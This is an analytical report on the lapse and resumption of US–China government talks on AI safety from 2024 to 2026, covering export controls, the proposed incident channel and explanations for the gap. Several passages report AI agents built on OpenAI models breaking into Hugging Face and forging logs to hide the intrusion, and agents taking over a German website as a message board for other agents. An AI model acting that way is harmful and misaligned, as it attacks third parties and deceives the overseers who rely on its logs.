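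Responsibility in China was just as scattered. The foreign ministry could conduct talks but could not direct the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the police or the army. In sensitive cases the state planning commission could overrule the commerce ministry. The closest equivalent to an American-style testing centre was the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes. The network does not test models itself. Some of its members do, but one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was on the US Entity List. American officials who wanted to discuss test methods therefore had no obvious counterpart.

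The use of AI in cyberattacks had brought the governments together, but it was also one of the hardest subjects for their experts to discuss. Americans accused China of hacking their critical infrastructure, so the talks risked revealing methods to a suspected attacker. The Asia Society thought it might be easier to begin with preventing the use of AI to make biological or nuclear weapons, because neither government wanted other groups to have that ability. The US Energy Department had been running classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. But Mythos had drawn politicians' attention to hacking.

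The Asia Society's account fits what the sources told Reuters in July, that preparations were unfinished and participants undecided. It does not claim that bureaucracy was the whole cause, and calls mistrust and competition fundamental. The eventual session also counts against giving bureaucracy too much weight. The governments held it through Bessent and He without settling which agency in either country should be responsible for AI, and they could have met on the same basis in June if both had wanted to.

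But the AI talks needed the attention of trade negotiators Bessent and He, who were busy with other disputes. Transport Topics reported that when the two spoke on 30 July, they discussed threats to the trade truce, including rare earths and American farm products.

### A summer of accusations and incidents

Relations over AI worsened while the officials prepared for the talks. One dispute was over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to acquire some of its abilities cheaply. In April the White House science office had complained that this copying stripped out safeguards, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving it. In the summer Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's model Fable to build its K3 model, according to Reuters' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*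 (2026).

American officials thus saw copying as a safety problem as well as theft, since a distilled model could give criminals dangerous abilities without the original model's protections. The administration considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, including K3. Chinese officials would see such restrictions as another trade barrier, and they wanted the issue on the September agenda.

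In early summer the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, the Asia Society reported. Officials feared that foreign governments or criminals could jailbreak the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) instead reports that the administration pressed Anthropic to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Either way, the government showed that it could cut off foreign users at short notice, and the Asia Society thought this would encourage companies abroad to consider Chinese models, which the US government could not switch off.

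The restriction was temporary, but it added to an existing dispute. Chinese researchers argued that nobody could assess a system's safety without access to it, and American officials tended to hear this as a demand for American technology. By then, both governments were separately trying to keep their strongest models away from foreigners. No source reports that either government postponed the talks because of copying or access, but these disputes made officials warier and gave them more to argue about, which may have slowed the talks.

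The summer's accidents probably had the opposite effect. In July almost 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, and forged logs to try to hide the break-in. OpenAI and outside researchers published their findings in late August. Reuters then revealed that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board for other agents. The Hugging Face attack came too late to explain why the talks missed Bessent's target, but it changed what they would be about.

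In May Bessent had talked about keeping models out of the hands of terrorists and criminals. By early September the United States also wanted to discuss how to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested that laboratories in both countries police themselves and share information. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a leading American company and had not been stolen by terrorists. This gave Chinese officials a complaint they had lacked at Geneva. Scott Singer told Reuters that the Chinese side doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models sufficiently.

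American officials had wanted China to take loss of control seriously. In 2026, after seeing American systems misbehave, China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks". A blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI apply equally to both countries' models.

Other contacts continued. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese officials on the American proposals, and experts and officials discussed guardrails at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August. The Tsinghua and Brookings group also published a joint report, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) concluded from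 that summer's conferences that the governments had moved further apart in larger forums. But at a G20 meeting in North Carolina at the start of September, China signed American-backed principles that discourage new AI-specific rules. Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, there and called the meeting "great".

The arrangements were still unsettled a few weeks before the first session. Reuters' sources expected talks in mid-September, but a Treasury spokesperson said no meeting was planned. Either He Lifeng or Ding Xuexiang, a more senior vice premier who coordinates technology policy, might lead the Chinese side. Chinese officials had repeatedly told the Americans that they saw the AI talks as a major result for the Washington summit on 24 September. The summit gave both governments a deadline, which Bessent's forecast in May had not.

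## September to December 2026: the talks resume under the trade negotiators

He Lifeng led a delegation to New York in September 2026 for what China counted as the eighth round of trade consultations with the Trump administration. The negotiators were short of time because the previous autumn's trade truce would run out on 10 November and Xi was about to begin a state visit to Washington. The round covered tariff cuts, the new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and He also discussed AI.

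### The session in New York

The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of national security incidents. Bessent justified this as a move towards "more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers, The Business Times reported. China had not yet publicly accepted the proposal.

Greer said that export controls had not been on the agenda when the delegations discussed AI. If so, the two governments had avoided the disagreement that spoiled the Geneva meeting, perhaps because Chinese officials could raise chips elsewhere in the trade round. Xi still wanted looser restrictions on advanced chips when he went to Washington that week, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026).

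China's commerce ministry briefed the press on the session on 24 September. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that He Lifeng and Bessent had held the dialogue as the "lead persons" for their countries, a detail missing from the English account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This settled who would lead for China, which had been in question over the summer. The ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, added that follow-up work would also stay within the trade mechanism. The AI talks thus had two fixed chairs, which they had lacked since 2024, but they depended on the availability of two men whose main job was trade.

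Neither government said how long the AI discussion lasted, but it was probably short. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, that time had been very tight and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces the account's report.

The two governments' public positions left few subjects for the talks. Bessent had recently warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race. China's foreign ministry had called American technology executives' appeals to slow AI development "fear-mongering", and the Chinese government denied that its companies were copying American models. Neither side was offering to slow down, but each could still want to hear quickly about the other's accidents. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said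 on Fox News that the administration mainly wanted to talk about "avoiding shared risks".

### Two texts from the Washington summit

Trump set a limit on the AI talks before he met Xi, writing on social media on the morning of Thursday 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi said in his opening remarks that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, The Korea Times reported. Both men could hold these positions as long as nobody proposed a rule restricting developers.

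Late on Friday night the White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It was the administration's first summit fact sheet to include its AI talks with China, as those issued after the Busan and Beijing summits had not mentioned AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) set out the American wording, and The Straits Times quoted the Chinese foreign ministry's version.

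| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
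| Word for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" |

After Geneva, each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. This time, the two passages are close to translations of each other, which suggests that officials agreed on the wording before publishing. The phrase "risks and benefits" also combines what the two governments had wanted to discuss since Woodside, where the American text was about hazards and the Chinese text was about cooperation.

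AI was a minor item in the American account. The fact sheet, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists it after drug precursors, petroleum, two giant pandas for Atlanta, tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, coal, rare earths, Iran and arms control. The Chinese government gave AI more prominence, including it as one of eight "deliverables and understandings" from the visit, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid supplement by the state newspaper China Daily in the Los Angeles Times.

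The leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments treated the military arrangements and the AI channel as separate matters, though a military AI system might well cause an incident that both are meant to handle.

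#### The dispute over the name

The American term was new even to the American negotiators. After the New York session, Bessent said the talks would be called the "US-China AI dialogue". By the end of the week, the White House had changed "AI" to "SI".

Chinese officials continued to use "AI". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used it on 28 September, according to the Xinhua account in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026), and the commerce ministry did so the next day when it confirmed the channel. American officials kept to "SI" from then on. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, also adopted "SI", explaining that it is "commonly known as artificial intelligence".

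The difference in wording is mostly presentational, but it could cause trouble in a text about incidents. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. If an official read "SI incident" that way, the channel would cover almost nothing that has happened so far, and would exclude the attack on Hugging Face in July. Trump uses the word for all AI, so the American side presumably means the broader category. A shared definition would remove the doubt, whichever name each government prefers.

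Asked whether a dialogue between two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo said that China wanted to keep up the exchanges with the United States, but that the United Nations should remain the main channel for global rules. Chinese officials had taken the same position in Geneva, and in 2026 they could accept a two-country dialogue without changing that position.

### What the incident channel still lacks

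Berkowitz wrote that some commentators compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. In September the two sides agreed to establish a channel and left these details for later.

The channel lacks a definition of an "incident". Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in comments quoted by The Straits Times whether the word meant a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. Officials and commentators have since described the channel's scope in different ways. Bessent spoke of national security incidents in New York and of "serious incidents" in November. The summit texts do not qualify the word. Yuyuan Tantian wrote about models that get out of control or escape.

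These descriptions lead to different conclusions about whether the US should have told China about incidents that had already happened. When agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company's software attacked another company in the same industry. Under Yuyuan Tantian's description, the US government should have told China. Under Bessent's first description, it probably would not have had to unless officials judged that the attack threatened national security. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government data portal, but Australia is not part of a channel between the US and China.

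It is also unclear who would answer, a question Wu raised too. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but the US Treasury and a vice premier's office are not obvious contacts for a night-time call about an intrusion into a power grid. Several agencies in each country have a claim to the job, and the summer's disputes had not settled which was in charge. Officials at either end would also depend on companies for the information behind any warning they passed on. The American arrangements for testing models before release are voluntary, and OpenAI and outside researchers published their findings on the July attack only in late August.

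Yuyuan Tantian set out the remaining gaps in more detail than either government. Its report proposed that the November session should do three things:

- agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
- settle which incidents a government must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't;
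- connect the two-country talks to wider discussions, so that China takes a full part and other countries have a say.

The second item is the most demanding. The report argued that the channel could not remain a verbal promise and that failure to report should have consequences. It also argued for a regular flow of reports rather than an emergency telephone, because nobody can work out how the risks are changing without a collection of cases. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for much the same reason.

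Neither government will accept a penalty imposed by the other, so it is hard to see what consequences would work. The most likely consequence is that a government that learns the other has concealed an incident will stop reporting its own. This gives both sides very little reason to be honest unless they expect the arrangement to last.

Even with a definition and a deadline, a government might not believe a message sent through the channel. The most useful message would be that an attack by AI agents was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. To be believed, the caller would need to add evidence, such as the agents' logs or the developer's test records, which could expose company secrets or security flaws. The earlier Track 2 exercise about a downed plane suggested that the channel would be more useful if the dialogue had already covered how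 each country tests its models.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian that he expected the federal government to move slowly and thought California could go first, building trust and a framework that others could adopt. California can't speak for the United States, but many of the companies whose systems might cause an incident have their headquarters there, so its reporting rules could supply some of the information the channel needs. Yuyuan Tantian presumably liked the idea because it offers a way forward if the federal government loses interest.

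### Bessent's speech and the new chip rules

Bessent described the American aims most fully on 10 November, in a prepared speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said that the leaders would advance the new dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week, and that its purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

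The September texts had promised only an exchange of views and an incident channel, so testing was an addition, at least in public. It also moved the talks closer to prevention. Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two governments, having agreed to talk about risks, should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (Abiri 2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*). Abiri was writing about obligations, whereas Bessent's "best practices" would leave those steps to the developers' discretion.

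Bessent tried to lower expectations, saying that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and that their interests would not always coincide. According to The Straits Times, Trump had said at the time of the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent could go little further than exchanging test methods without contradicting Trump.

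The speech did not mention the scandal then dominating news about chips. The New York Times had reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company or national secrets had been compromised. Huang resigned within days. The scandal drew attention to the alleged smuggling of Nvidia's best chips to China. It also exposed a disagreement over chip restrictions between Bessent's department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Bessent had openly acknowledged.

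On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres outside China where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Chinese developers could get around the earlier controls by renting chips abroad. Export rules traditionally apply when goods cross a border, but a developer that rents time on chips in another country imports nothing and can train a model there much as it would at home. By restricting this remote access, the department was extending the controls from the sale of chips to their use. The change also affects the safety talks, because laboratories need computing power both to build dangerous models and to run large numbers of tests on them.

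China's response was milder than in 2025, when it had answered American controls with limits on rare earths. Zhou Mi, the commerce ministry researcher, blamed differences between American agencies, which left Chinese officials free to keep negotiating with the Treasury while objecting to the Commerce Department's actions. His explanation was probably too generous, since Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that everyone in the administration was "committed to following President Trump's instructions", and that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips.

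The H200, which Trump had cleared for sale to China a year earlier, remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence. Bessent said they were ordering few of them because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If Chinese orders were that low, losing access to more American chips would have hurt China less than it once would have. However, Bessent had reasons to play down the effect of the rules, and the new limits on renting would affect developers who did not need to order chips.

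Scholars such as Xiao Qian had asked both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The United States introduced some anyway, but the leaders still met on schedule. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had told AFP that the Nvidia scandal was unlikely to dominate the agenda or damage relations between Trump and Xi. Bessent said later that the spying allegations did not come up in their meeting.

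### Shenzhen, in writing and on television

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump told him that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Trump's opening remarks covered the Strait of Hormuz, Iran, trade and American farmers.

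Farm goods were an easier subject than AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that the two sides might want to begin with something simple that would produce results and build trust, and that AI and chip controls were much more contentious. The new Board of Trade has a target of $30 billion of goods in each direction and a working group on agriculture. The White House said in September that the leaders had made the board operational, but according to the Chinese commerce ministry it first met on 13 November, by video. The incident channel may take similarly long to go from announcement to use.

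#### What the governments wrote

The written record of the meeting has little on AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. Xi had said almost the same at the White House in September. The Czech site Centrum.cz pointed out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the foreign ministry's account includes the principle but no specific limits on military systems.

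This sentence records something Xi said and is not evidence that Trump agreed to it, although he would have had little reason to object. It also does not specify who must exercise control or over which systems.

#### What Bessent told CNBC

The next day Bessent went much further with his claim about human involvement in military decisions, which VOA did not find in any written statement. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip.

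AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways during the interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved.

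In an air campaign, the first version would require a person to take part every time software picked a target or rerouted a drone. The second would require a person only for the larger actions, and someone would have to define which those are. The third would require only that a commander approve the campaign as a whole, even if software then chose every target. The first would restrict armed forces that already use AI to sort intelligence and identify objects in drone footage. The third would require almost no change, because no government is known to let a machine start a major operation.

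Centrum.cz asked the same question about the American position, whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm each strike. Neither government has answered it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, they have not explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They would also have to decide which operations count as major.

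Kitsch Liao, who works on China at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the understanding but thought it needed clear limits. He told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Under the pressure of war, he said, commanders could rely on its recommendations unless someone had defined which decisions people must make. Human control would then have failed even if a human had signed every order. Liao also complained that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. The unofficial dialogues have been doing this kind of work.

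The gap between Bessent's account and the written one has at least two plausible explanations. The presidents may have agreed on the point aloud, in an hour when they also discussed trade and Iran and everything had to be translated. Or Bessent may have taken Xi's general phrase about human control, applied it to the armed forces and reported it as an agreement. He was in Shenzhen and knows what was said, but he was also defending a trip that had produced no trade agreements. The Chinese government has little reason to correct him, since the principle is popular and commits China to nothing. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments included it in their accounts of the Lima meeting.

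#### Trump on global rules

Trump said publicly that week that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not permit rules that destroyed the technology's potential. In his remarks at the summit, VOA reported, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said that "we have to watch it".

These remarks rule out most of what Chinese officials have asked for on global governance, including a leading role for the United Nations. They don't rule out the incident channel, because a telephone line would not regulate anyone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks, because it "gives him more leeway". Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers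 were already using.

Some Americans wanted far tighter limits on AI than Trump did. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine people staying in control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat whose party had just won control of Congress in the midterm elections, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither Trump nor Bessent was offering China anything like a pause or a ban.

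### The session set for 27 November

Both governments had promised the dialogue would meet again in November, but only one report gave a date. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, wrote in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had formally confirmed 27 November. It said preparations were under way within the trade mechanism, and that the two teams had held several exchanges, in person and online, about the agenda, participants and topics.

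The report is plausible but not strong enough to rely on alone. Its account of the New York session matches the Chinese commerce ministry's. It differs from the summit texts on one point, because it puts the deadline for the next round at the end of the year instead of in November. The date in the report was the Friday after Thanksgiving, when many American officials take a holiday, though a video call would still have been possible.

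By 4 December, neither government nor the press had reported a session on that day, so it is unknown whether it took place. The lack of any report is some evidence that it did not, because the Treasury and the Chinese commerce ministry had both publicised the earlier session within days. It is not proof that the meeting was cancelled, since Xinhua's first report gave the New York talks on AI one sentence, and a technical call between deputies might have received none.

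The governments may also have decided that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was enough. Bessent had said in his speech that it would advance the dialogue, so officials could present it as the November exchange they had promised. But on 24 November, five days after the meeting, Caixin's caption beside Abiri's article still described the next dialogue as due that month.

If the session was delayed, the trade calendar is a likely cause. Bessent and He had to prepare for a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi that year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two governments had left the final tariff cuts and the future of the truce to that meeting. The truce would now expire on 10 January 2027. As of early December, the definition of an incident and the names of the people who would answer the call were not public.

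## Rivalry or circumstance: explanations of the gap

The 28-month gap between the Geneva meeting and the New York session has two main explanations. According to the structural explanation, lasting rivalry over power and technology kept the two governments from talking about AI, and would have done so whoever was in office. According to the contingent explanation, the talks lapsed because of an election, a change of staff, poor preparation and a lack of urgency in Beijing, any of which could have been different.

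Few people hold either view exclusively. Jake Sullivan believes that Chinese officials see traps in American proposals, which supports the structural explanation, and that Trump's team had no interest in the talks, which supports the contingent one. If rivalry caused the gap, another is likely whenever the rivalry gets worse, but if an election and poor preparation caused it, officials could prevent the next one with a fixed schedule and staff who stay in their jobs.

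### How rivalry could have stopped the talks

According to the structural argument, if governments believe that the first country to build the most advanced AI systems will gain a lead that keeps growing, each will want to be first and will distrust any agreement that might slow it down more than its rival. Aalok Mehta described American policymakers reasoning this way as late as May 2026.

Suppose the United States proposed that neither country train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, slightly above what American companies already use. The limit would barely restrict American companies at first, but it would stop Chinese companies from catching up. A Chinese official could not tell whether the Americans feared an accident or wanted to stay ahead, because the proposal would be the same either way. American officials have a similar problem when Chinese researchers argue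 that nobody can judge a model's safety without access to it. The researchers may want to test the model or to copy it.

A government could prove its good faith by giving up something valuable. For example, the United States could relax its chip controls, or China could let inspectors into its laboratories. But rivals are unwilling to make such concessions, so they make proposals that require little sacrifice and continue to suspect each other. This can happen even if both sides are sincere.

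Seth Center, who led the State Department's side in Geneva, gives an American version of the argument in an NPR interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He said the American delegation took the presidents' instructions on AI safety seriously, while the Chinese delegation, though professional and courteous, "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He doubts China will ever put AI risk above its geopolitical ambitions. He thinks Chinese leaders may see American executives' calls for a slowdown as a chance to keep selling Chinese models around the world while Americans argue among themselves.

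Chinese suspicions mirror his. Before the September summit, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In July, Xi had called for AI to stay under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The United States has justified blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, so Chinese officials have reason to fear that it will use AI safety the same way.

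American officials also remember earlier negotiations with China, over its entry into the World Trade Organization and over hacking during Barack Obama's presidency. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials in Washington now think the resulting agreements put American companies at a disadvantage. They expect China to ask for concessions on the grounds that it is behind in AI.

In April 2025 Camp and Bachman listed three obstacles to cooperation: competition between the two countries' AI industries, disagreement over the role of the United Nations, and different ideas of what AI governance should protect. All three existed before Trump returned to office and would have remained if he had lost the 2024 election.

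The belief in a race may be less solid than this account suggests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies promoted it from about 2017, first to resist regulation and later to win military contracts and looser rules. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". In November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might not be able to control far more capable systems.

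By 2026 the belief had lasted nine years, through two changes of president. That is long enough to treat it as fixed when explaining a 28-month gap, even if companies helped to create it and so could help to weaken it. It is also hard to know how differently officials would have thought without the companies' lobbying, since the military uses of AI would have worried them anyway.

### How circumstance could have stopped them

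The explanation from circumstance is that the channel was weak from the start and then lost the few people who maintained it. Middle-ranking officials met once, with clashing agendas, and set no date for another meeting. Chinese leaders accepted that the subject mattered but were in no hurry. Then a new US administration took office and did not want the talks.

On the Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass blamed the clash of agendas in Geneva on poor diplomatic groundwork. Center and Chris McGuire describe the clash as a Chinese choice. It is therefore evidence for either explanation, depending on whether better preparation would have helped. The New York session gives Hass's explanation some support, since by Jamieson Greer's account the two sides discussed AI there and kept chip controls off the agenda.

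The American election could also have gone the other way. In Beijing in August 2024, Sullivan suggested that Kamala Harris would keep Biden's approach of managing competition with China, according to The Irish Times' *Xi Jinping and Joe Biden likely to meet by year's end* (2024). A Harris administration would probably have kept some of the officials working towards a second round, or appointed people who agreed with them. It might well have held that round in 2025, though nothing suggests it would have been more productive than the first.

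Sullivan, who had spent four years managing the rivalry, told The Wire China that during the transition he thought Trump might either seek a grand bargain with China or slide into an almost unlimited trade war. He thought Trump's choices could take the relationship in either direction.

The Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel and the State Department's special envoy post did not survive the change of president mainly because generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the talks, rather than agencies with technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. A new president replaces most of the council's senior staff but few of the people at a technical agency.

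The turnover of US officials after the 2024 election does not fit neatly under either rivalry or circumstance. The election result was uncertain, but senior officials are always replaced when the presidency changes party. Any channel that depends on White House staff is at risk every four years, whether or not the other country is a rival.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations differ on when talks should stop, when they should restart, and what should affect them in between.

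| Question | If rivalry caused the gap | If circumstance caused it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do talks stop? | Under any president | When people or priorities change | No second round in Biden's last eight months, or in the first 20 months of Trump's second term |
| What else do the governments discuss? | Little that involves sensitive technology | Whatever they have told their negotiators to discuss | In 2025, five trade rounds and a summit; they traded some chip controls and left out AI risk |
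| Do chip controls matter? | Looser controls help the talks, tighter ones stop them | There is no close link | The US cleared the H20 and H200 chips for sale, and no AI talks followed for months; talks resumed amid new restrictions |
| What restarts the talks? | Lower tension or a change in the balance of power | New people or a new priority | The same leaders, a six-month-old trade truce, and a new alarm about hacking |
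| What can they discuss? | Narrow subjects, with no limits on what either side builds | Possibly much more, with good preparation | Narrow subjects |

The Geneva meeting took six months to arrange. In January 2024, an American official could say only that it would probably take place in the spring, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024). By that standard, the second round was not late until mid-November 2024, after Trump's election, so only about two months of unusual silence fell under Biden. This weakens an apparent objection to the contingent explanation, that the gap opened under Biden, whose officials wanted the talks.

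In the 2025 trade negotiations, American and Chinese negotiators traded chip-design software for rare earths within weeks. This rules out a simple version of the structural explanation, in which rivals cannot make deals about sensitive technology. A better version is that rivals bargain when each can hurt the other immediately and can see whether the other is keeping its side of the deal. AI safety met neither condition, so this version explains well why the negotiators ignored it in 2025, but less well why the governments put it back on the agenda in 2026, when it still met neither.

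A government can see AI as a race with China and still want talks. Biden's officials wanted to keep the US lead and imposed chip controls to do so, but they also asked for talks on AI. Trump's officials wanted to keep the lead too, but did not ask for talks until the spring of 2026. The two teams differed in how dangerous they thought AI was, and Trump's team changed its mind about that within a few weeks.

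The evidence on chip controls supports the same conclusion, with some complications. In May 2024 Manoj Harjani wrote for RSIS that the election was unlikely to change American efforts to limit China's technology, and that Trump would probably be more aggressive than Biden. Instead, Trump cleared the H20 and then the H200 for sale to China, but the AI talks did not resume for months. American chip policy was less fixed than the structural explanation implies.

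Tighter restrictions did not prevent the restart either. In an article published on 31 August 2026, Xiao listed that summer's disputes. After Moonshot released K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of AI hegemonism. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters. A Chinese government database of software flaws listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao feared that these measures could undermine the dialogue, but the New York session took place less than three weeks after her article appeared.

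The chip rules of 16 November came too late to show whether such rules would have stopped the talks from restarting. Trump and Xi met three days later, but neither government has reported the AI session that was due by the end of that month. If China postponed it because of the rules, that would be among the best evidence for the structural explanation. Chinese officials have not said so far that it did, and trade officials were busy with other matters, which could also explain a delay.

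Rivalry can explain why the talks were easy to drop, but it cannot explain on its own why they stopped and started, because it was present in May 2024, when the two sides talked about AI, in 2025, when they did not, and in September 2026, when they talked again.

### Other channels under the same rivalry

The governments have kept up other channels while competing just as hard, and some have lasted much better than the one on AI.

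China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and its climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recounts this in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. At their Woodside meeting, which also produced the AI channel, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military contacts. In early 2024 Sullivan wondered aloud whether those contacts would continue "even in the face of future turbulence", according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

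The maritime talks continued. The two armed forces meet under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to discuss how their ships and aircraft should behave when they encounter each other. They met in 2025, the year of the 145% tariff, and again in Hawaii in May 2026, according to Global Times. The next meeting, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, began two days after the new chip rules, and the two sides agreed on topics for a 2027 meeting. Another military group, on crisis prevention and communication, held its fourth meeting in Washington at the beginning of November.

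The maritime talks had restarted and the AI talks had begun at the same summit, under the same rivalry. That rivalry is arguably more dangerous at sea, where warships and aircraft can collide, yet in 2025 the naval officers met and the AI officials did not. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren give an explanation that has little to do with how hostile the two countries are. They find that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and has practical or strategic value for both sides. The AI channel of 2024 had no schedule and a very broad agenda, and the two sides wanted different things from it.

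Even regularly scheduled talks can be broken off. China ended the maritime talks, among other contacts, in 2022. But when the presidents decided to restore them, officers on both sides already knew what to resume. The AI officials had met only once, and most of the Americans lost their posts.

The nuclear arms control talks are a closer parallel. China suspended them in July 2024, after a single round in November 2023, to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, which shows how easily an unrelated dispute can end new talks. Kimmel also thinks China is racing towards nuclear parity because it doesn't want to negotiate limits while it is behind, and he sees a parallel with AI.

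But China announced that it was suspending the nuclear talks and gave a reason. It never announced or explained a suspension of the AI talks, and about six weeks after stopping the nuclear talks it said the second AI round would take place. Chinese leaders had just cut off talks on one subject to punish the United States, and they could have done the same with AI. It is more likely that both governments neglected the AI channel than that one of them closed it.

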